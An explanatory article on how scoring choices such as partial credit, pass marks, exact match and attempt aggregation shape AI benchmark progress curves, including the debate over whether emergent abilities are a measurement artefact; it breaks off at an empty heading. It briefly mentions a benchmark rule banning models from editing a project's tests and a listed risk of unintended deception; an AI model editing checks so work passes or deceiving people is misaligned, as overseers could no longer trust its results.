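# How benchmark scoring shapes the progress curves that AI researchers see

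## How a test score becomes a progress curve

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking the answers. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and track the field over time. A progress curve plots benchmark scores against each model's size, training computation, training loss (roughly, its error in predicting text) or release date. Laboratories, governments and forecasters use these curves to judge how fast AI is improving and whether the next gains will be gradual or sudden. The shape of a curve depends on both what the systems can do and the testers' choices about marking, averaging and publishing.

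The same answers can produce two different curves. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the freelancing company Toptal, gave seven current models 100 programming tasks with five attempts at each, which produced 3,495 graded runs. Each task had a list of weighted criteria, so a run could earn partial credit for the share of the work it got right. The records also show how many runs met every requirement, so the same runs can be given all-or-nothing scores, where a run earns 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

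| Model | Mean score with partial credit (%) | Runs with full marks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 8.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 26.6 |

The best model scores about twice as high as the weakest with partial credit, but about 27 times as high when only full marks count, and four of the seven models then score almost zero. The seven were released at around the same time, so the table ranks them but doesn't show progress over time. But if one laboratory had released them in this order over several years, it could have published either a fairly steady climb or a long stretch near zero followed by a leap, depending on the scoring method.

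Any such score depends on a finer-grained quantity, the underlying performance. Here it is the weighted share of the criteria that a run met. Elsewhere it might be the speed of a program or the probability of getting each step right. The pass mark is the level of underlying performance at which an all-or-nothing score changes from 0 to 1. In the right-hand column of the table, the pass mark is at the top of the range.

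### From one answer to a curve

Marking a single answer already involves judgement. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, each criterion gets a mark between 0 and 1, and a run's mark is normally the weighted sum of these. The engineer who wrote the task can override that sum with two kinds of pass/fail rule. If a run fails a "blocker", a criterion the engineer considers essential, its mark is capped, for example at 0.60. If it fails a "gate", such as a ban on editing the project's own tests, its mark is 0. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated that removing both rules would add 3.7 points to Claude Opus 5.5's score and 2.9 to GPT-6 Astra's, and would not change the ranking.

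The testers then combine the marks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work for AI agents, computes two averages from the same attempts. Write q for the mark, between 0 and 1, on one attempt at one task, with N tasks and R attempts per task:

- mean reward = (sum of q over all tasks and attempts) / (N × R)
- full-pass rate = (number of attempts with q = 1) / (N × R)

The second formula depends only on whether q reached 1, so an attempt with q = 0.95 counts the same as one with q = 0.

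When a model attempts each task several times, its score also depends on how the attempts are combined. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 averages 67.3% over its five attempts, but scores 80.9% if only the best attempt at each task counts. Claude Fable 5.1, whose results vary more between attempts, goes from 46.5% to 66.7%. The order of the top two models, Opus 5.5 and Astra, also depends on this choice. Opus 5.5 leads by 47 tasks to 36 on tasks with full marks at least once, but trails by 9 to 15 on tasks with full marks all five times. Vrdoljak and colleagues point out that a user who can check several attempts would favour Opus 5.5, while one who needs a single attempt to be right would value Astra.

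Testers can plot a raw percentage on the score axis, or they can rescale it between reference points. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on designing algorithms, scores each task on an increasing scale of quality, with reference points at an uninformative model, the baseline and the optimum. It rejects the simpler measure of whether a submission beat the baseline, because that gives only "one bit" and hides the difference between failing narrowly and failing completely.

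The horizontal axis matters as much as the vertical one. On a logarithmic axis of training compute, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so a straight line means that each further gain of the same size takes, say, ten times as much compute as the last. An axis of release dates doesn't separate the effects of the different things that changed between two dates. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CurveShift* that testers usually run newer models with newer harnesses, the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools and memory. A rise in scores over time can therefore come from the model, the harness or both.

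Finally, the curve depends on which tasks, runs and models people choose to include. Toptal's team selected its 100 tasks because current models found them hard, which lowers current scores and leaves more room for improvement. The team also discarded and reran attempts that hit the limit on steps or output length, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both models would have scored lower if the team had counted those attempts as zeros. Developers also choose which versions of a model to submit and which results to announce.

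### What a pass mark does to a steady rise

A pass mark can turn steady improvement into an S-shaped curve. Suppose that underlying performance is normally distributed across tasks with a standard deviation of 1, and that an answer passes if its performance exceeds 2. As the mean rises through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the pass rates are about 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%.

The mean gained exactly 1 each time, but the pass rate gained about 14 points, then 34, then 34, then 14. A reader who saw only the pass rates would see a slow start, a surge and a slowdown. The surge comes when the middle of the bell curve crosses the pass mark. A higher pass mark delays it. At a pass mark of 4, the same five means give pass rates of roughly 0%, 0.1%, 2%, 16% and 50%, which looks like a sudden late rise.

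Comparisons between two groups are even less stable. If one group starts with a mean of 0 and another with a mean of 1, and both gain 0.5, the real distance between them stays the same.

- At a pass mark of 1.5, the pass rates go from 7% and 31% to 16% and 50%. The gap widens from 24 points to 34.
- At a pass mark of −0.5, they go from 69% and 93% to 84% and 98%. The gap narrows from 24 points to 14.
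- At a pass mark of 0.75, they go from 23% and 60% to 40% and 77%. The gap stays at 37 points.

One observer could report that the weaker group is falling behind, another that it is catching up, and a third that nothing has changed, all without making an arithmetic error. In AI, the two groups might be open and closed models, or two companies' products.

### Proficiency rates in American schools

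Education researchers had this problem long before AI researchers did. The No Child Left Behind Act, the US federal school law that took effect in 2002, set a goal of 100% proficiency but let states choose their own proficiency standards. A high rate in one state could therefore reflect a lenient standard, strong pupils or both. Most states judged a school's standing and its progress by the percentage of pupils above the "proficient" cut score, or pass mark.

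In *The problem with "proficiency"*, Andrew Ho (2008), a specialist in educational measurement, argued that this percentage gives a partial and often misleading picture of trends, of gaps between groups of pupils and of changes in those gaps. He was describing the mechanism in the calculation above, where the result depends on how many pupils score near the cut score. Earlier work on real test data had found that a different cut score could change the size of a trend in a gap and even reverse its direction. The calculation above assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The American Institutes for Research (AIR, 2021) warns that the limitations grow worse when they do not, which it says is most of the time.

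The law also gave schools a reason to focus on pupils just below the cut score. Ho, in *Beyond the Bubble*, a research project he began in 2009, pointed to growing evidence that accountability by proficiency rate encouraged targeted teaching and outsized gains among these pupils. A cut score distorts measured progress even when nobody responds to it, but when teachers do respond, pupils' performance also changes, and it changes most where the proficiency rate is most sensitive. A rising rate is then evidence of some real learning, but poor evidence of how much pupils in general have learned. AIR recommends reporting several measures side by side, so that one can make up for what another leaves out.

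### Three ways to mark four statements

All-or-nothing scoring and proportional credit are two ends of a range, and an examination can use a scheme between them. Since 2025, Vietnam's national school-leaving examination has included questions in which candidates must judge each of four statements true or false. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists the official marks as 0 points for no correct answers, 0.10 for one, 0.25 for two, 0.50 for three and 1.00 for all four. Proportional credit would give 0.25 for each correct answer, and so 0.75 for three.

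To compare the rules, suppose a candidate judges each statement correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability of getting all four right is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. The probabilities of getting exactly three, two and one right are 0.292, 0.049 and 0.004. The expected mark under the Vietnamese rule is 0.656 × 1 + 0.292 × 0.50 + 0.049 × 0.25 + 0.004 × 0.10, or about 0.814. The other values in the table come from the same calculation under each rule.

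| Accuracy per statement | All-or-nothing | Vietnamese rule | Proportional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flips) | 0.063 | 0.306 | 0.500 |
| 75% | 0.316 | 0.585 | 0.750 |
| 90% | 0.656 | 0.814 | 0.900 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Between 50% and 100% accuracy, proportional credit rises in a straight line. All-or-nothing credit gains 0.25 from 50% to 75% accuracy and 0.68 from 75% to 100%. The Vietnamese rule gains 0.28 and 0.42 over the same ranges, so its curve also steepens, but less.

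Models do not make their mistakes independently, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the shortfall by giving eight models 632 items from 21 official examinations. They define the shortfall as the average amount by which the official mark falls below proportional credit on the four-statement questions.

| Model | Statements judged correctly (%) | Official points per question | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
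| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3 | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7 | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.5 | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6 | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0 | 0.867 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.6 | 0.830 | 0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2 | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6 | 0.597 | 0.159 |

The shortfall tends to grow as accuracy falls, but not always. Claude Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B but earned slightly fewer points, because the score also depends on how errors are spread across questions. Qwen3.5-27B got all four statements right on 81.0% of the questions, whereas independent errors at its level of accuracy would have produced only about 74%. Its mistakes were concentrated in fewer questions, so it lost fewer points under this rule than it would have if they had been spread out.

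In an extreme case, the researchers compared Qwen3.5-27B with a fixed string of answers that did not depend on the questions. On the 2026 Biology paper, each got 11 of 16 statements right. The model got 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right across the four questions and scored 1.75 points, while the fixed string got 2, 4, 1 and 4 right and scored 2.35.

A small difference in points can change a model's ranking considerably. On the 2025 History paper, switching from proportional to official marking moved Qwen3.5-27B from the 90th percentile of human candidates to the 77th. Which mark is better depends on its purpose. An examining body may have good reason to withhold credit for knowledge that is only mostly reliable, but the same rule hides some of the gradual learning that a researcher may want to see.

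### Floor, ceiling and resolution

A test cannot show differences in ability below its floor or above its ceiling. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, each got full marks on eight of the eighteen complete Vietnamese test papers, so no later model can score higher on those eight. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best systems.

The score that indicates no knowledge is often above zero, because guessing earns marks. A candidate who flips a coin for each statement expects 0.306 points on a four-statement question. Over a whole exam, Nguyen and colleagues put the expected score from random answers at 19.75% in Mathematics and 27.25% in subjects such as History. A model that scored 27% in both would therefore show some knowledge of Mathematics but none of History.

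Resolution is the smallest difference a test can detect. It depends on the marking and on the number and choice of items. Results on Vietnam's examination come in steps of a quarter point, so it cannot separate two models whose marks are closer than that. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, rerunning the models on the same tasks would shift their scores by between 0.4 and 1.9 points either way, but a different and equally reasonable set of 100 tasks could shift them by between 3.3 and 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 3.6 points over GPT-6 Astra is within that uncertainty. A small step or short plateau on a progress curve may therefore reflect only which tasks were chosen.

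Floors and ceilings can also make progress seem to shift from one kind of task to another. Meng and colleagues studied records from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents on tasks with known human completion times. Before September 2024, success rose by about 10 percentage points a year on tasks of under a minute and by 6 points a year on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour. Afterwards, success on the short tasks stayed roughly flat, while success on the longer ones rose by 37 points a year. This makes it look as if newer models improved in a different way, with their gains concentrated on hard tasks.

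To test that reading, the researchers fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives the probability p that a system of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

The units of this scale are called logits. When ability rises a little, p rises by about p × (1 − p) times the gain. That factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and less than 0.05 when p is 5% or 95%, so the same small gain in ability raises p about five times as much in the middle of the range as near either end. A steady rise in ability would therefore raise scores on easy tasks first, then medium tasks, then hard ones.

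The fitted model predicted the fastest improvement, 38.8 points a year, on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, which was also where the data showed the fastest improvement. It fitted less well elsewhere. For tasks of one to four minutes, it predicted 31 points a year against an observed 17, and for tasks of over four hours, it predicted 13 against 21.

The excess on the hardest tasks might be a real change. METR's records are not enough to tell, because harnesses changed along with the models, so Meng and colleagues turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that models answer without a harness. Models released after September 2024 did about 0.40 logits better on its hard problems than their results on easier ones implied, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to about 25%. OpenAI's models account for much of the effect, and without them the uncorrected estimate drops from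 0.45 to 0.15 logits. The limits of the scale therefore produced most of the apparent shift towards hard tasks, but a smaller part was probably real.

### Why the shape depends on the scale

The pass mark is one case of a more general problem. A monotone change of scale is any conversion that keeps scores in the same order, such as replacing percentages with their logarithms. The right conversion can turn any rising curve into any other. Suppose a model's score rises over time as s(t), but somebody would prefer a different rising curve, g(t). Relabeling each score s(t) as g(t) keeps the scores in the same order and produces exactly that curve.

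The same results can accurately be described as slowing or steady progress, depending on how they are scored. Suppose three successive models answer 90%, 99% and 99.9% of questions correctly. Accuracy rises by 9 points and then by 0.9, so progress seems to be coming to a stop. But each model makes a tenth as many errors as the one before, so the improvement is steady when errors are plotted on a logarithmic scale.

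Rescaling a finished curve preserves the ranking of the models on it, but rescaling each answer before averaging can change the ranking, as it did when Claude Sonnet 5 fell behind Qwen3.5-27B in the Vietnamese examination. An all-or-nothing rule also erases the differences among answers below the pass mark by scoring them all zero.

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, prove formally that a score with a pass mark can jump from 0 to 1 when the underlying quantity crosses that mark, however small the steps in which the quantity rises. They also consider answers with k parts that must all be correct. If a model gets each part right with probability s, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability s^k. That curve stays low for longer than the curve for a single part and then climbs more steeply. For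 instance, if the error rate on each part falls in inverse proportion to the square root of a model's size, the model must be about 15 times larger to reach 90% accuracy on four-part answers than on single parts.

This result shows that an all-or-nothing score can jump even when the underlying change is gradual. It does not show that the change is always gradual, so some jumps may still reflect sudden changes in ability. Much of the dispute over emergent abilities, which researchers report as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, is about whether those abilities appear suddenly or improve gradually.

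Anyone who calls progress "sudden" or "steady" therefore needs a reason for preferring one scale. Sometimes the reason comes from how the system is used. If a bank cannot accept a transfer unless all four fields are correct, the full-pass rate is what matters to the bank, and a sharp rise in that rate makes the system much more useful to it even if the model improved smoothly. Partial credit is more useful for forecasting the next model's performance, because it can show improvement before a model gets any answer completely right. A scale can also use a unit from outside the test. METR's time horizon, for example, measures a model's ability by how long skilled humans take to do the tasks it can complete at a given success rate.

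A straight line through past results is a much weaker reason, because some scale will produce one for any rising record. The reason becomes stronger if researchers fix the scale first and the line then predicts the scores of models they have not yet tested.

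## GPT-3 arithmetic and the sudden jumps on BIG-bench

The best-known dispute about scoring and progress curves began with GPT-3's results in arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described GPT-3, OpenAI's family of eight language models, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI tested the models on 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each type and counted an answer only if it matched the correct one exactly. The largest model solved 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and 9 to 10% of five-digit ones. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of every other type of problem.

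GPT-3 is long out of date, but its arithmetic results became a standard example of a sudden gain. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic noted that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The score was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Yet the training loss of such models fell so regularly with size that developers could predict it. The researchers compared this contrast to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day.

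### The claim that abilities emerge

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models, and argued that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extending those models' curve. On a graph, the score stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above it.

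Many of their cases came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers across the field. On one of its arithmetic tests, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion. Similar curves appeared for unscrambling words, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling and answering questions in Persian. Another appeared on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, where models of about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing and models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei's later blog post, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, listed 67 examples from BIG-bench and 51 from MMLU.

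The definition covers abilities that appear at any speed. It came from Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, which used "emergence" for any qualitative change caused by an increase in scale and "phase transition" for sharp changes. Wei and colleagues used both terms for their curves, and much of the later argument was about sharpness. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) objects that "emergence" has a stricter meaning in the study of complex systems. There, it means that a system reorganises so that a simpler description is enough to predict it.

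The Word in Context test, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows why unexpected rises are a problem for forecasters. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Because scores had stayed flat as the models grew, GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame. But Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, so neither had needed fixing.

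However, size alone did not determine when an ability appeared. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training data and architectural differences might explain this.

### Why the jumps worried people

If a harmless skill such as addition can appear without warning, a dangerous one might too. Ganguli and colleagues argued that abrupt gains make it hard to be sure a model is safe, because tests on small models may not show what a larger one can do. Wei and colleagues listed possible future risks, including hidden vulnerabilities, unintended deception and the production of harmful content.

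The concern reached public debate in 2023, when more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. The letter warned of a race to "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer for policymakers from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the results of earlier attempts to predict larger models' abilities as "decidedly mixed".

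It matters to developers and regulators whether the jumps reflect sudden changes in the models' abilities or result from the way the benchmark is scored. If the scoring produces them, a finer-grained score might give early warning of new abilities.

### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring method had produced many of the reported jumps. The explanation starts with how a language model writes text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) and produces one token. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01.

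The derivation has three steps.

1. Suppose that the average loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, where c is a positive constant and α is negative: loss(N) = (N / c)^α
2. Reversing the logarithm gives the probability that one token is correct: p(N) = exp(−loss(N))
3. If an answer has L tokens, all of which must be right, and the tokens are independent, the probability of a correct answer is: p(N)^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

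The third quantity is the expected score under exact match, which gives credit only if the answer is identical to the target. Schaeffer and colleagues compared it with token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, the expected distance is about L × (1 − p). The table shows both scores for a five-token answer.

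| Probability that each token is correct | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 removes one wrong token from the average answer, and so does raising it from 0.70 to 0.90. The first improvement adds 14 points to the exact-match score, while the second adds 42.

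The same arithmetic roughly explains the GPT-3 results. If a three-digit sum is treated as three independent digits, a score of 8% implies that the model got each digit right about 43% of the time, and a score of 80.2% implies about 93%. Between the two models, which differ 13-fold in size, accuracy rises by 72 points on whole answers but by about 50 points on single digits. That is still a large gain, but the smaller model no longer looks almost unable to add.

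The formula also shows that exact match delays the rise in the score without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis of model size. Under a power law, multiplying the loss by the answer length L has the same effect on the score as making the model smaller by a fixed factor, so the curve for five-token answers is the single-token curve moved to the right. A graph of the same models therefore includes more of the flat stretch before the rise. The steepness of the rise depends on how fast the loss on that task falls, which the derivation takes as given. The GPT-3 figures imply that the loss per digit fell almost in inverse proportion to model size.

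Some evidence suggested that loss on arithmetic falls smoothly. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported that the loss on correct arithmetic answers improved steadily with size, although it also described "phases of learning" in which small models did not seem to understand the question. A power law need not hold everywhere, though. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe it as the middle part of a longer curve that starts with a plateau and ends at a floor. Schaeffer and colleagues used the power law as an illustration and said their argument did not need that exact form.

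### Errors that come together

The tokens of an answer are not independent. The GPT-3 paper reported that the model often failed to carry a 1, a mistake that links one column of a sum to the next. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their independence assumption is false, but said the approximation still gave curves of the same general shape as the published ones. In an appendix, they also assumed that every token has the same chance of error, an assumption they called "empirically false".

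As in the Vietnamese examination, the effect depends on how the errors are spread across answers. If each of five tokens is correct 90% of the time and no answer contains more than one error, 50% of answers are fully correct. If errors are independent, 59% are fully correct. If each answer is either all right or all wrong, 90% are fully correct. In this last case, exact match equals token accuracy, so requiring a whole correct answer does not delay the rise.

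GPT-3's results also show that the same per-token accuracy does not fit sums of different lengths. If the largest model had kept the digit accuracy implied by its three-digit score, it would have solved about 75% of four-digit additions and 69% of five-digit ones. It solved about 25% and 9 to 10%. Longer sums evidently made each digit harder to get right, besides having more digits. The formula therefore explains well how a smooth gain can look sharp, but it does not reliably predict scores on a new task.

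### Too few test items

A second problem is that exact match can push true scores so close to zero that a small test may miss them. A model that gets 31% of tokens right would get about 0.3% of five-token answers fully right if token errors are independent. On a test of 100 items, it would have about a 74% chance (0.997^100) of scoring zero, which would appear on a graph as no ability at all.

The remedy is a longer test. With 1,000 items, the chance of a zero score falls to about 5%, and with 2,000, to about 0.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a test's resolution as 1 divided by the number of items, so a 100-item test cannot measure differences smaller than one percentage point.

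This problem probably had little effect on the original GPT-3 results, which used 2,000 problems of each type. Other tests were much shorter. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) tested GPT-3 on only the first 100 problems in each of OpenAI's sets because access to the model was limited. A BIG-bench task on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues counted as emergent, had 32 items. Even when a test is long enough to detect a score of 0.3%, that score looks like zero on a graph that runs from 0% to 100%.

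Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed to the small number of large models. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and PaLM had only three sizes. Of the 67 BIG-bench abilities on Wei's list, 25 first appeared in the largest PaLM model. PaLM had no model between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so nobody could tell whether those scores had risen gradually or jumped.

### Rescoring GPT-3's answers

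Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt, and scored the same answers in two ways. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then jumped, while performance measured by token edit distance improved steadily.

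Next, they generated more test problems and scored the answers by exact match. All the models, including the smallest, now did better than chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts if each extra token multiplies the chance of success by a similar amount.

The comparison between the two scores is strong evidence because the answers were identical and only the marking changed. The evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth is weaker because it rests on four models, the largest of which is 26 times the size of the next largest. Either a gradual rise or an abrupt one within that gap would produce the same four points.

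Token edit distance is only one way to give partial credit. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer complained that exact match treats a small numerical error as no better than an enormous one. But edit distance doesn't measure the size of an error either. If the correct answer is 2000 and each digit is a token, 1999 has four wrong digits and 9000 has only one. Researchers would need a third score to measure how close the models came to the right number, and it might give another curve.

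### The BIG-bench count

At the time, outsiders could not run most of the other models in the dispute, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results to examine which metrics, or scoring rules, produced the jumps. They reasoned that if the jumps reflected changes in the models, the jumps should appear under every reasonable metric.

To search for jumps automatically, they used a measure from the BIG-bench project called the emergence score. It divides the difference between a model family's highest and lowest scores by the typical step from one model size to the next, and makes the result negative if performance fell with size. In symbols, if y₁, y₂ and so on are the scores in order of model size:

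emergence score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring scores)

Suppose four models score 1, 2, 3 and 61. The range is 60 and the steps are 1, 1 and 58. The typical step is 1, so the emergence score is 60 divided by 1, or 60. If the models score 1, 21, 41 and 61 instead, the range is still 60 but every step is 20, so the emergence score is 60 divided by 20, or 3.

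Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most five showed any possible emergence. Because a high emergence score only suggests a jump, the researchers also used Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities. The abilities on that list appeared under four of the 39 metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

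The explanation predicts this pattern, but the count alone cannot prove it. If most BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them even if the metrics had no effect on the curves. A fairer comparison would use the share of each metric's curves that contain a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that some jumps might be luck. They counted at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations, although they put the total at about a million. With that many curves, a few would probably seem to jump by chance.

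The researchers' next test avoided the problem of uneven use by changing the metric on the same tasks. BIG-bench had published LaMDA's outputs, so they took tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. This metric measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. For a question with two options, it is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option, and lower is better.

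| Probability on the correct option | Multiple-choice grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 |

The grade changes only between 0.49 and 0.51, the effective pass mark, while the Brier score improves in every row. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score. This result extends the explanation beyond long answers, because a multiple-choice question needs only one correct choice.

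### An earlier check with a different result

Wei and colleagues anticipated much of this argument in 2022, when they warned that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They also checked six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped, and found that the loss on the correct answers improved as the models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed near chance.

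They still doubted that the metric fully explained the jumps. On three tasks that required written answers, they tried BIG-bench's other metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for text that resembles the target. The jumps remained under all of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some partial-credit metrics can also change sharply. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the results, so one zero makes the whole score zero. A correct three-word answer can score 0 because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly. This weakens Wei and colleagues' evidence from those two metrics, but BLEURT works differently because it uses a trained model to judge similarity.

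On three of the multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues tracked the probabilities that LaMDA gave to the correct and incorrect options. Among smaller models, the average log probabilities of the two moved together as size increased, and they separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. The smooth fall in loss among the small models may therefore show that they got better at handling the questions in general. They may have improved little at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the ability that the researcher wants to measure.

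### Jumps made to order

In their last set of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image-processing networks, for which they knew of no claims of emergent abilities.

The researchers first trained small networks called autoencoders, which compress an image and then try to rebuild it, on a standard collection of photographs. As the networks grew, the average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly. The researchers then defined a new score, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this score stayed low and then rose sharply, much like a published BIG-bench curve.

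The researchers did the same with networks that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with network size. When the network earned credit only for getting every character in a group right, the curve stayed low for longer and then climbed sharply. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the jump was clearest when they plotted only a few network sizes.

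These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can create a curve that looks like an emergent ability, but they cannot show that it created the curves for GPT-3 or PaLM. That evidence has to come from the language models' own outputs.

### What rescoring can settle

When researchers rescore the same model outputs with a different metric, any change in the shape of the curve must come from the metric. So a jump that appears under exact match and disappears under edit distance is poor evidence that the model itself changed suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues established this only for two arithmetic tasks and the LaMDA tasks they rescored. They wrote that their paper should not be read as saying that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also accepted that some abilities might really appear abruptly, for example if a task needs several separate skills and only larger models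 learn them all.

At least 93 of the 137 abilities on Wei's list first appeared in PaLM or DeepMind's Chinchilla. The researchers could not query either model, so for these two they could study only the published scores.

Stanford HAI's article drew a much broader conclusion, that nobody needs to worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that if it emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The tests do not support that much confidence, because the researchers found the smoother curves after the larger models existed and did not use a finer score to predict the performance of an untested model. To get early warning of a dangerous ability, a developer would have to choose the right score in advance, measure it on smaller models and know what level would make the ability dangerous.

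A suitable score may also be hard to find. In its 2026 slides on *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the ReFORM Reading Group questions whether many of the abilities that people care about depend smoothly on the probability of each token. A sum has a known correct digit in each place, but a working program can take many forms, so the probability of matching one reference solution token by token may be a poor guide to whether a program runs. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that the best metric depends on what people value, and that they knew of no studies of whether human judgement has its own thresholds.

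Later researchers have tested finer scores and compared models by training loss instead of size, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

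## Whether the jumps remain under finer scores

The argument that emergent abilities are a "mirage" can mean three different things:

- the curve is smooth under some metric;
- researchers could have forecast the useful ability before they trained the model that had it;
- nothing changed abruptly inside the model.

Each can be true without the others. A curve may be smooth only under a score that nobody thought of until the large model existed, so nobody could have used it to predict the jump. An abrupt change inside a model may be easy to forecast if it always comes at the same point in training. A smooth average over many skills can hide a sudden change in each one. Rescoring GPT-3's and LaMDA's answers provided evidence only of smooth curves, and only on a few tasks.

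### When only the whole answer counts

In reply to the metric explanation, Jason Wei argued that only a fully correct answer counts in arithmetic. A sum with four of its five digits correct is of little use to the person who asked for it, so exact match is the relevant metric, and a jump in it is a real jump in usefulness. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) similarly argued in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smoother substitute metric does not explain why exact match, the score evaluators care about, rises so suddenly.

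A model can improve gradually and still become useful suddenly, as with the bank transfer that needs four correct fields. The disagreement is about forecasting. A developer might use an early rise in accuracy on individual digits to predict when whole answers will be correct, but that method greatly overestimated GPT-3's score on four-digit sums. Wei's objection still partly holds unless researchers can forecast exact-match scores themselves.

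### Training loss on the horizontal axis

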